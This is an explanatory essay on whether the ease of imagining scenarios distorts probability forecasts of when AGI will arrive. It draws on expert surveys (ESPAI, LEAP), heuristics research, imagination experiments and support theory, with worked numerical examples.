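# How Ease of Imagining Scenarios Affects Probability Estimates for When AGI Arrives

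## Timeline forecasts and the claim about imagination

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. People in the field call a forecast of when it will arrive a timeline. Governments, companies and researchers use timelines to decide what to prepare for and how fast. No established theory gives the date, so most timelines rest at least partly on human judgment. People are known to often treat an event as likely when they can easily picture it or think of a story leading up to it. This ease, called imaginability, may have little to do with how probable the event is. If forecasters rely on it when they think about AGI, they may give too little probability to AGI arriving late, by an unusual route or never. They may also make the opposite mistake and give too little to AGI arriving soon.

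### Curves, medians and tails

Nobody knows the year AGI will arrive, so a careful forecaster doesn't name a single year but gives the probability that it will have arrived by each of several dates, such as the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. Plotted against time, these probabilities form a cumulative probability curve. The curve never falls, since AGI that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2045. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, and the late tail is the probability that falls on dates well beyond the median. If a forecaster gives probability *n* to AGI never arriving, the curve levels off at 1 − *n* instead of reaching 100%.

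Take two imaginary forecasters, Anna and Ben.

| AGI has arrived by the end of | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2035 | 25% | 25% |
| 2045 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 80% | 55% |
| 2100 | 95% | 60% |
| Later than 2100, or never | 5% | 40% |

Anna and Ben both have a median of 2045, so reporting only medians would hide that Ben gives eight times as much probability as Anna to a century without AGI. An error in the tail can therefore leave the median unchanged. Suppose Anna decides that she has neglected the late cases and moves ten percentage points from 2045–2060 to after 2100. Her median stays at 2045. If she takes the ten points from the years before 2045 instead, her median moves to about 2050 (assuming that the curve rises evenly between the dates in the table).

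Conditional medians are more likely to mislead. Forecasters sometimes report the year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving if it arrives before some cut-off. Ben gives 60% to arrival by 2100, so his conditional median is the year his curve reaches 30%, around 2037. Anna's, worked out the same way, is around 2044. Ben's date is seven years earlier even though he doubts AGI far more than Anna does.

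### The two surveys

Much of the evidence on what experts expect comes from two surveys with very different designs. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the older and larger. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who published in leading AI conferences and journals. The 2023 round drew 2,778 respondents. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought", reports results from the 2024 round.

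For the 2023 round, Grace's team wrote to everyone at six publication venues whose contact details it could find. This came to around 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on AI risk. Grace defends this design at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, but writes that readers should treat the forecasts as "rough estimates".

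*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 2022 and 2023 rounds and gives the exact definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. The second milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), sets the same standard for every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Respondents to the HLMI question were also told to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption".

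Each respondent supplies three points on a curve. Half get fixed-years questions, which give a number of years (usually 10, 20 and 50) and ask for a probability. The other half get fixed-probabilities questions, which give a probability (10%, 50% and 90%) and ask for a number of years. Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and take the mean of all the curves. A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so the method cannot represent "never", and a respondent who suspects that HLMI may be impossible is counted as expecting it very late. The mean also doesn't show how much respondents disagree, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, includes a band showing where the middle half of the individual curves lie.

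The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 as a monthly survey that questions the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The panel recruited 339 experts: highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy. It also surveys members of the public and a group of superforecasters, people with a top record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

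LEAP panelists usually give a range by stating three values, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They also write down their reasons. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Because panelists give a range, Murphy and colleagues could calculate that 49% of the variation in the forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between people.

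LEAP's definition of AGI differs from HLMI in nearly every respect. The system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional (as of 2025) on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast is for when more than half of LEAP's own panelists will agree that such a system exists.

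### Where forecasts stood in 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. If that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100 and, if that happens, a 50% chance by 2047.

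The 2050 figure is a conditional median, like Ben's 2037. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives approximate overall probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% before 2100. The overall probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s, and the remaining 20% is for "2100 or later, or never". Quoting 2050 as the experts' even-odds date leaves out that 20%. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, and they may not match any single panelist's view.

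The combined forecast in the 2023 ESPAI gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It put the 50% date for FAOL, a milestone that sounds almost the same, at 2116.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects major advances much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have its automated researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

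These dates are for different events. HLMI includes physical work such as surgery and wiring a house, which LEAP's definition excludes. LEAP's date depends on a majority of panelists recognising AGI, which may happen some time after AGI arrives. The AI Futures Project's milestone covers only one occupation. An automated AI researcher in 2027 is logically compatible with AGI being recognised in 2050. However, a 23-year gap would surprise Lifland and colleagues, who expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, to begin in 2027.

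Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from what each person finds easy to imagine.

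### The claim in four premises

The claim that imagination distorts timelines is about AGI arriving late, in an unusual way, or both. An arrival is unusual if it differs from what most people now picture, which is companies steadily improving large neural networks with more data and computing power, without major interruptions. AGI might instead come after a long stagnation, in which investors give up on today's methods and a new approach appears a generation later. It might come after a war that destroys the chip factories, or after a treaty that halts the largest training runs for thirty years. It might also come from a different method, such as a detailed simulation of the human brain.

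Stagnation, war and treaties would all delay AGI, but a small laboratory with a new idea could build it before the large companies do. A forecaster who neglects unusual scenarios may therefore predict a date that is too early or too late.

The argument runs as follows.

1. Forecasters judge dates partly by constructing scenarios, that is, stories with causes and steps that end in AGI arriving at a certain time.
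2. Difficulty in constructing a scenario lowers the probability that people give to its outcome.
3. Late and unusual arrivals are harder to construct than early ones.
4. The usual ways of collecting and combining forecasts do not remove the error.

Therefore late and unusual arrivals get too little probability.

The word "partly" matters in premise 1 because some forecasters extrapolate a trend in computing power or test scores to find the year it will cross a threshold. The extrapolation itself does not require imagining a scenario, though forecasters may still imagine one when they choose the threshold or decide whether to trust the trend to last.

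Premise 2 supports the conclusion only if the discount for hard-to-picture outcomes is larger than the difficulty warrants. Sometimes an outcome is hard to picture because there are few ways for it to happen, and then a lower probability is correct.

Premise 3 rests on a difference in the material available to forecasters. A forecaster can explain how AGI might arrive in 2029 by pointing to existing companies, models and budgets. To explain how it might arrive in 2085, the forecaster has to invent decades of history, including why present methods stalled, who paid for research in the meantime, which idea was missing and who found it. Any one such history looks far-fetched, but there are a great many of them, and the probability of late arrival is the sum of all their probabilities.

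Premise 4 is as much about arithmetic as procedure. Averaging many forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that everyone shares. If every respondent's probability of AGI arriving after 2100 is ten percentage points too low, the average will be ten points too low as well, however many people respond.

Some forecasts have thin tails because they deliberately exclude certain scenarios, which is not an error. The HLMI question assumes no major disruption to science, and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so events such as a war or a treaty are left out. Readers make a mistake if they treat these conditional forecasts as unconditional.

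Nobody can settle the matter by checking old AGI forecasts against the outcome. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and a forecast for 2085 will stay unresolved for a long time. The evidence for or against the premises has to be indirect, coming from experiments on judgment and from patterns in survey answers.

### The rival claim

Someone who accepts premises 1, 2 and 4 but rejects premise 3 can reach the opposite conclusion. On this view, rapid change is harder to picture. To imagine AGI within three years, a forecaster has to fit a long series of advances into a short time and then picture a world in which their own profession may be obsolete. Nothing in ordinary experience resembles that. Late arrival may take little effort to imagine, since a forecaster can suppose that each year will look much like the last and leave the distant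 date vague. If so, forecasters give early arrival too little probability.

Recent forecasting errors fit this view. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Those who overestimated it were mainly leaders of AI companies, and only slightly. LEAP's eighth wave contains a small example. Panelists forecast how long a software task the best AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, but the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Neither case shows why the forecasters underestimated progress, and a failure of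 imagination is only one possible explanation. Both cases also concern progress over months, whereas the original claim is mostly about what happens after decades.

The two claims can also both be true. Forecasters might find it equally hard to picture a world transformed by AGI in 2029 and a world still without AGI in 2090, and so concentrate their probability on the decades between. Their medians could then be about right even though they gave too little probability to very early and very late arrival dates.

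## Does ease of imagining change judged probability?

Premise 2 is that people judge an outcome less probable when they find it hard to construct a scenario leading to it. Psychologists have run experiments on imagination and probability since the 1970s, but most of these asked people to imagine things that are easy to imagine. Premise 2 depends on the fewer experiments that tested what happens when imagining is hard.

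### Recalling, picturing and explaining

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common or probable something is by "the ease with which instances or associations could be brought to mind". This shortcut, which they called the availability heuristic, usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to find. For example, people find it much easier to think of words by their first letter than by their third. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, such as K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often in third place, but 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters.

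In another experiment, closer to the problem of late AGI, they showed 54 people two grids of crosses, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two. A path runs from the top row to the bottom through one cross in each row. Both grids have 512 paths (8³ and 2⁹), but 46 of the 54 people thought the first grid had more, and the median estimates were 40 for the first and 18 for the second. Paths through the second grid are longer and overlap more, so they are harder to picture and to tell apart. The possible histories in which AGI arrives in 2085 are also long, numerous and hard to tell apart, and forecasters may underestimate how many there are. The analogy is loose, though, because a forecaster has to weigh histories by their probability as well as count them.

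A unique future event has no past instances to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that someone who wonders whether a couple will divorce can either recall similar couples or make up a story that ends in divorce. They thought that when an event seems to have no precedent, people make up stories, and if "no reasonable scenario comes to mind" they judge the event impossible or highly unlikely. This is nearly the same as premise 2, but Tversky and Kahneman were speculating at the end of their paper, and none of their ten experiments tested the idea.

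Kahneman and Tversky later named this use of stories the simulation heuristic. In *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981), they describe how a person sets up a mental model of a situation, runs it from present conditions, and judges an outcome's probability by how easily the model reaches it. They compare this to the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer runs a model thousands of times and counts how often each result appears. But a person runs only a few simulations and doesn't choose them at random.

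Kahneman and Tversky studied which details people change when they imagine a different outcome. They gave 123 students a story about a man who dies in a collision at a crossroads and asked them to complete his family's sentence "If only...". Students tended to undo the accident by replacing something unusual with something normal, such as by having him take his regular route home. None had him reach the crossing two or three seconds earlier, though that would also have saved him. The researchers called changes towards the normal "downhill" and changes that introduce an unlikely event "uphill", and found that uphill changes were rare.

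If people also avoid uphill steps when they simulate the future, they should underestimate outcomes that depend on surprises. Kahneman and Tversky predicted a bias against events that can happen "in a multitude of unlikely ways", which describes late AGI well. They also predicted that people would underestimate the results of slow, incremental change. The effect of this second bias on timelines is less clear, because steady improvement of today's models and slow accumulation of new ideas are both incremental. Kahneman and Tversky presented both predictions as untested hypotheses.

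A forecaster can recall past cases, picture the outcome, or look for reasons why it would happen. For AGI, these differ greatly in difficulty. Nobody can recall an earlier arrival of AGI, though people can recall how long other technologies took. Picturing a world in which AGI arrives in 2085 may be easy, because films and novels supply the images. Explaining why it took until 2085 is much harder. The results of an experiment on picturing an outcome therefore may not apply to explaining it.

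### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than did those who imagined Ford winning. This shows that imagining affected predictions, but not whether it raised the imagined winner's judged chances, lowered the rival's, or both.

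In Carroll's second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, an honour for the best teams. But the two groups' predictions of the team's season record did not differ. If imagining had changed what students believed about the team, both predictions should have differed between the groups. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined outcome, and their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it.

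In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter asked participants to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Afterwards, the participants believed more strongly that the event could happen to them. The researchers also approached homeowners about cable television. Those who imagined the benefits of cable were more likely to request a free trial and eventually subscribe than those who received an information packet, according to *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour* (Thomas, Hannula and Loftus, 2006). This result shows that imagining can change behaviour as well as questionnaire answers. It is weak evidence that imagining changes judged probability, because someone who has imagined enjoying cable may simply want it more.

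Whether forecasters imagine themselves in a scenario probably affects how likely they think it is. In a 1983 experiment by Craig Anderson, people judged situations more likely to happen to them after imagining themselves in those situations than after imagining someone else in them. A forecaster who imagines AGI arriving in 2085 may not live to see that year.

Repetition can strengthen the effect, as Szpunar and Schacter (2012) point out in their review. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* reports an experiment in which 22 people rated events they had imagined often as more plausible than events they had imagined less often. The difference was consistent but small, with average ratings of 2.93 and 2.60. People who work in AI may go over the same near-term scenario many times a year, in planning meetings and in conversation, so repetition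 could affect them more than it affects students in a single session.

### When imagining is difficult

Premise 2 could be false even if all of this is true. Imagining something easily may raise an estimate, while struggling to imagine it leaves the estimate unchanged. To test this, an experimenter has to get people to try to imagine something and find it difficult.

In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested this with an invented disease. Some participants read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, and others about symptoms that were hard to imagine. (A week of headaches is easier to picture than a fault in an organ a person has never felt.) The researchers asked some participants to imagine having the disease, while others only read about it. When the symptoms were easy to imagine, those who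 imagined the disease thought they were more likely to catch it than those who only read about it. When the symptoms were hard to imagine, those who tried to imagine the disease thought they were less likely to catch it than those who only read about it.

This is the most direct evidence for premise 2. People may think a disease with obscure symptoms is rare whether or not they try to imagine it, which is why the comparison with readers matters. Those who tried and failed to imagine the disease gave lower estimates than the readers did, which suggests that the failed attempt itself lowered their estimates.

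Even without that fall, a weaker form of the claim about AGI could be true. The probabilities of early arrival, late arrival and no arrival must add up to 100%. If vivid scenarios raise the probability of early arrival, a consistent forecaster has to lower at least one of the other two. The probability of late arrival may therefore fall even if nobody finds late arrival hard to imagine.

Students might be unusually open to suggestion about a disease they have never heard of. *Effects of Risk-Focused and Recommendation-Focused Mental Imagery on Occupational Risk Communication* (Welbourne, Hartley and colleagues, 2008) reports a study of 314 farmers who knew the risk from experience. They were recruited at a state fair in the southeastern United States and had farmed for 22 years on average. All of them used skid steer loaders, small machines that sometimes overturn or crush the operator. Half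 read a safety leaflet describing accidents to other workers. The other half read about the same accidents in the second person, with instructions to imagine themselves in the cab.

The instructions affected how strongly farmers agreed that they were at risk of such an accident, and ease of imagining accounted for part of the effect. However, Welbourne and colleagues did not control ease. They asked the farmers to rate how easily they had formed a picture, and a farmer who already felt at risk may have formed one more easily. The imagery leaflet also addressed the reader as "you", which could have made the danger feel more personal even if the reader imagined nothing. The experiment does show that such effects can occur even in people with two decades of experience.

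Norbert Schwarz argues in *When Thinking Feels Difficult* (2005) that people treat the ease or difficulty of thinking as information, apart from the content of their thoughts. This may explain why a failed attempt to imagine an event might lower an estimate of its probability. In an experiment that Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe, Schwarz and colleagues asked some participants to recall 6 occasions on which they had behaved assertively and others to recall 12. Those who recalled 12 found it difficult, and they rated themselves as less assertive than the others did, despite having twice as many examples.

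Later work doesn't always show this pattern. Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk*, asked 143 people to think of either fewer or more people in their social network who had died. Those who had to think of more deaths gave higher estimates of mortality. The number of examples seems to have mattered more than any difficulty in recalling them, though even the longer list may have come easily. Such experiments are hard to interpret because a task that makes recall feel harder usually also changes what people recall and how much, so either the feeling or the content could explain the result.

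### Treating the hypothesis as true

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments on imagining and explaining and proposed that both tasks raise confidence in a hypothesis by making people temporarily assume it is true, so ease may not be what matters most. People who imagine a Carter victory take it as given and check how well it fits what they know about the election. This changes how they frame the problem, how they weigh evidence and what further information they look for. A poor debate by Ford, which might otherwise have looked like a minor stumble, now looks like the cause of his defeat. Afterward, they are more confident in the hypothesis and less confident in its rivals.

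On this account, asking about an event can have the same effect as telling people to imagine it. Hirt and Markman (1995) note that specifying a future event for people to think about makes it seem more likely. A survey that asks when AGI will arrive invites respondents to assume that it will. They then give "never" a lower probability because the question directs their attention away from it, even if it would be easy to imagine.

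Koehler's proposal fits Carroll's finding that adding an explanation made no difference, since students who merely imagined the outcome had already assumed it. It fits the disease experiment less well. If assuming a hypothesis always raised confidence in it, people who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms should have judged the disease more likely, but they judged it less likely. A natural repair is that the assumption raises confidence only when the person can make the hypothesis fit. Ease of imagining would then matter as a sign of a good fit.

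It also remains unclear whether judged probability changes because people imagine an outcome or because they think of reasons for it. *Use of the availability heuristic in probability estimates of future events* (Levi and Pryor, 1987) describes an experiment on this question, which compared people who imagined outcomes with people who imagined reasons. Carroll's result doesn't clearly favour the image, because a student who pictures Carter's victory speech can hardly avoid thinking of why he won, so an instruction to explain adds little. For AGI in 2085, the reasons are harder to imagine than the outcome, since one AGI looks much like another whatever the date. The judged probability of late arrival should therefore fall a great deal if reasons matter, but only a little if the image does.

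### Memories that help and memories that interfere

The early experiments show that imagining a scenario changes probability estimates, but they don't explain where the material for imagining comes from. *Imagining the Future* (Bordalo, Burro and colleagues, 2024) offers a model of this and tests it on risks that were new to the people judging them.

1. A question about an event prompts a person to recall either statistics or personal experiences.
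2. Experiences compete for recall. Those that are frequent or similar to the event come to mind more readily, and each one that does makes the others less likely to. Psychologists call this interference.
3. The person uses the recalled experiences to simulate the event. The more similar they are to it, the easier the simulation.
4. The easier the simulation, the higher the estimate.

Every experience therefore raises the estimate by supplying material for the simulation, but also lowers it if it crowds out other experiences that would have been more useful.

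In a simplified model, a forecaster estimates the probability of a scenario by averaging scores for how much each recalled memory helps them imagine it. Suppose the scenario is that the world still doesn't have AGI in 2085, and two memories come to mind with equal force. The long wait for commercial fusion power helps a lot and scores 0.6, while a chatbot's foolish answer helps a little and scores 0.2, so the estimate is 0.4. If the forecaster also remembers last year's impressive new models, which score 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.3. If the third memory is instead the retirement of supersonic airliners, which scores 0.7, the estimate rises to 0.5. A new memory raises the estimate only if its score is higher than the average of the others.

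Bordalo and colleagues developed the model to explain odd results from three surveys about COVID-19 that they ran in 2020 with 4,525 people in the United States. Respondents estimated how many of every 1,000 infected people would die. The mean answer was 8.6% and the median was 3.3%, while scientists put the figure at about 0.68%. The middle half of the answers ran from 1.2% to 11%.

Some of this disagreement was related to people's experiences. Respondents who had been in hospital during the previous year for something other than COVID gave a mean estimate of 11.8% for the general population, against 7.9% for the rest. Older people gave lower estimates of their own risk of dying if infected, although their actual risk was higher. People aged 18 to 30 estimated 8% on average, when the risk was about 0.01%, and those over 68 estimated 3.6%, when it was about 4.7%. According to the model, a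 recent stay in hospital resembles serious COVID closely enough to help people imagine it, while older people's memories of the many other troubles they have survived make it harder to imagine.

The surveys also included a question on how many Americans have red hair. Respondents whose answers were in the highest third estimated COVID's fatality rate at 12.2% on average, compared with 7.0% for those in the lowest third. Bordalo and colleagues take this as a sign that some people find rare things easier to imagine than others do. A more mundane explanation is that some people give large numbers whenever they are asked for a count out of 1,000.

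The survey results are correlations, so Bordalo and colleagues also ran an experiment on the risk of a severe cyberattack. They prompted some respondents to recall particular experiences before estimating the risk. Recalling an experience raised estimates more when people saw it as similar to a cyberattack, even if it had nothing to do with computers. Recalling one experience also weakened the influence of others, as the model predicts. This is good evidence that what people happen to have in mind affects their estimates of unfamiliar risks, but the experiment did not test whether people judge a scenario less likely because they struggled to imagine it.

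If the model holds for AGI, two experts who have read the same papers may give different dates because their experiences differ. A researcher who entered the field in 2020 has seen little except rapid progress, and those memories interfere with imagining stagnation. One who saw AI funding collapse in the late 1980s can draw on that memory to imagine a long delay more easily. The model doesn't imply earlier or later dates in general.

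### From students to AGI forecasters

Participants in these experiments judged whether something would happen, usually soon and often to themselves, and in most of the experiments they did so just after they had finished imagining it. None estimated a date decades away, whereas an AGI timeline requires people to spread probability over a century. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, a conceptual paper on long-range thinking, argues that unprecedented and highly nonlinear futures demand more of the imagination than familiar sequences do. That seems likely, but it doesn't establish how much less probability people assign to such futures as a result.

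The experimenters also told participants to imagine the outcome, whereas nobody tells survey respondents to imagine AGI arriving in 2085. For premise 2 to apply, respondents would have to sense how hard that scenario is to imagine without trying to imagine it. Tversky and Kahneman found that people can do this with word puzzles. They gave participants seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make from nine letters in two minutes. Across 16 such puzzles, the average estimates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of words people made. It is unknown whether people can judge as quickly how hard a scenario is to imagine.

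Difficulty imagining a scenario changes a forecast only if the forecaster also takes the difficulty as a sign about AGI. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that people who struggle to recall many childhood events may blame their memory because they don't realise the task would be hard for anyone. An expert who thinks nobody could describe the research of the 2070s has no reason to lower the probability of AGI arriving then. But if an expert struggles to think of an obstacle that could hold up progress for sixty years, they may well conclude that there isn't one.

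Expertise could protect forecasters, but there is little evidence that it does. The farmers responded to imagery despite their experience, and Tversky and Kahneman saw no reason to think stockbrokers, political analysts or research psychologists were less prone to such biases. Experts can, however, recall statistics and trends instead of personal experiences, and in Bordalo and colleagues' model, people who recall statistics have less need to simulate. Experts on the LEAP panel also spend far longer on their answers than most experimental participants, and they write down their reasons. The extra thought could correct a first impression, but if Koehler is right, a panelist who explains a favoured date before settling on a number becomes more confident in that date.

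The size of any effect on timelines is equally uncertain. Plausibility ratings can't be converted into percentage points, and the COVID figures, though given as percentages, mix the effect of imagination with other differences between respondents. Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty imagining a scenario lowered its estimated probability by a third, roughly the gap between respondents who had been in hospital and those who had not. A forecaster who should give 30% to AGI arriving after 2100 or never would then give 20%, seriously underestimating that possibility.

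It is also possible that forecasters never judge late arrival directly. If a person estimates the chance of AGI by 2030, 2045 and 2060 and leaves the remainder for later dates, the probability of late arrival depends on those earlier estimates. The person has not considered the late scenarios at all, which is different from trying to imagine them and failing.

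## Unpacking, subadditivity and the "later or never" option

Many timeline questions name a few periods and group every other outcome into a catch-all such as "later or never". Even forecasters who could easily imagine AGI arriving late may give the catch-all too little probability, because people tend to judge a general description less probable than a list of the particular things it covers. Psychologists call replacing the description with such a list "unpacking", and they have measured its effect on doctors, car mechanics and search-and-rescue planners.

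### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), the best-known account of unpacking, Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "AGI arrives after 2060 or never" covers the same outcomes as "AGI arrives between 2061 and 2100, or after 2100, or never", so a consistent forecaster gives both the same probability. Tversky and Koehler predicted that people would usually give the longer description a higher probability.

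In the theory, a description is a hypothesis, and each hypothesis A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The hypothesis that a question asks about is the focal hypothesis. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Suppose a forecaster has support of 60 for "AGI by 2060" and 40 for "no AGI by 2060". The forecaster answers 60% when asked whether AGI will arrive by 2060, and 40% when asked whether 2060 will pass without AGI. The two answers sum to 100% whatever the supports are, because each is the support for one outcome divided by the total support for both.

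When people judge three or more options separately, their probabilities can sum to more than 100%. If the options are A, B and C, a person asked only about A weighs it against "not A", a single vague description that covers both B and C. B and C get less support this way than they would if each were considered separately, so A looks more probable. When the question is about B, A and C lose support in the same way. Each option therefore looks more probable when it is the one being asked about. This is an example of subadditivity, in which people judge a whole to be less probable than the sum of their judgments of its parts.

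Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, rule out the simpler explanation that people favour whatever a question asks about. If people did this, the probabilities they give to the two sides of a yes-or-no question would also sum to more than 100%, and they typically don't.

The 1994 theory assumed that a list has as much support as its items have when people judge them separately. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this assumption in 1997. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, the revised theory states that

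s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts of an event can raise its support, and judging them one by one can raise it further. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai describe how Rottenstreich and Tversky tested the effect of naming with a story about a criminal trial. Some people judged the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Others judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", and their median estimate was higher. The list may have reminded them of hung juries or drawn attention to a possibility they already had in mind.

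Naming the parts of an event doesn't always raise its estimated probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted this increase in three problems and found it in two. Listing unusual examples can even lower the estimate.

### A worked example with dates

Suppose a forecaster has support of 40 for AGI by 2035, 30 for 2036 to 2060 and 20 for "after 2060 or never". The total is 90, so the three options get about 44%, 33% and 22%. The survey's designers then split the last option into "2061 to 2100", "after 2100" and "never". The forecaster now considers each one separately and finds support of 12, 10 and 8. These add up to 30 out of a new total of 100, so their combined probability rises from 22% to 30% even though the forecaster has learned nothing new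 about AI.

Under the 1997 revision, the rise depends on how the survey question is posed. A forecaster who judges the three late outcomes as a single list might assign them support of 26 instead of 30, which gives them a probability of 27%.

Asking about each period separately can instead raise every estimate. Suppose that three groups of forecasters each judge one of the original three options, and that the options a group isn't asked about lose 30% of their support. AGI by 2035 then has support of 40 against 35 (70% of 50), which gives 53%. The middle period gets 42% and "after 2060 or never" gets 29%, for a total of 124%. Late arrival gets more than its original 22% because one group was asked about it directly, which suggests that its disadvantage comes from being the leftover option rather than from being late.

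The discount may also grow as the focal hypothesis gets stronger. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky proposed in 1997 that the residual keeps a share *w* of the support its parts would have separately, where

w = 1 − β·s(A)

and β is a positive number. Brenner and Koehler explain the idea with an election. When asked about a popular incumbent, people look for reasons why the incumbent might lose. When asked about a weak challenger, they are more likely to consider each of the other candidates in turn. Koehler and his co-authors tested the model with a murder story that had five suspects. Stronger evidence against every suspect made the five separately judged probabilities of guilt sum to an even larger total.

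The model implies that good news about AI lowers the judged probability of late arrival in two ways, by raising the support for early arrival and by reducing the share of support that later outcomes keep. Suppose β = 0.005, AGI by 2035 has support of 40, and the separate supports of the later outcomes sum to 60. The later outcomes then keep 80% of their support, and AGI by 2035 gets a probability of 45%. If impressive new systems raise its support to 60, its probability should rise to 56%. But the later outcomes now keep only 70% of their support, so the probability of AGI by 2035 rises to 59% instead. The new systems don't justify the extra three points, which come from paying less attention to the alternatives.

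Brenner and Koehler also found that people discount some parts of a residual more than others. A forecaster thinking about "later or never" might give a long stagnation nearly its full weight and hardly consider a treaty.

### Deaths, diagnoses and survival times

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people judged the probability that a death in the United States was due to various causes. They gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. Other participants judged natural causes as a whole and gave 58%.

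Participants might have taken a question about cancer as a hint that cancer is common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Participants had no reason to take their own digit as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still summed to more than 100%.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen to 59 hospital doctors in training at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told everyone that the woman had only one condition, so the probabilities should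 add up to 100%.

On the short list, doctors gave "none of the above" a probability of 50% on average. On the long list, they gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Some of this shift may come from a tendency to spread probability evenly across the options, since a doctor who did exactly that would have given 33% on the short list and 67% on the long one.

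Another experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues is closer to AGI timelines because it divided up time. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician judged the probability of only one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
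| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

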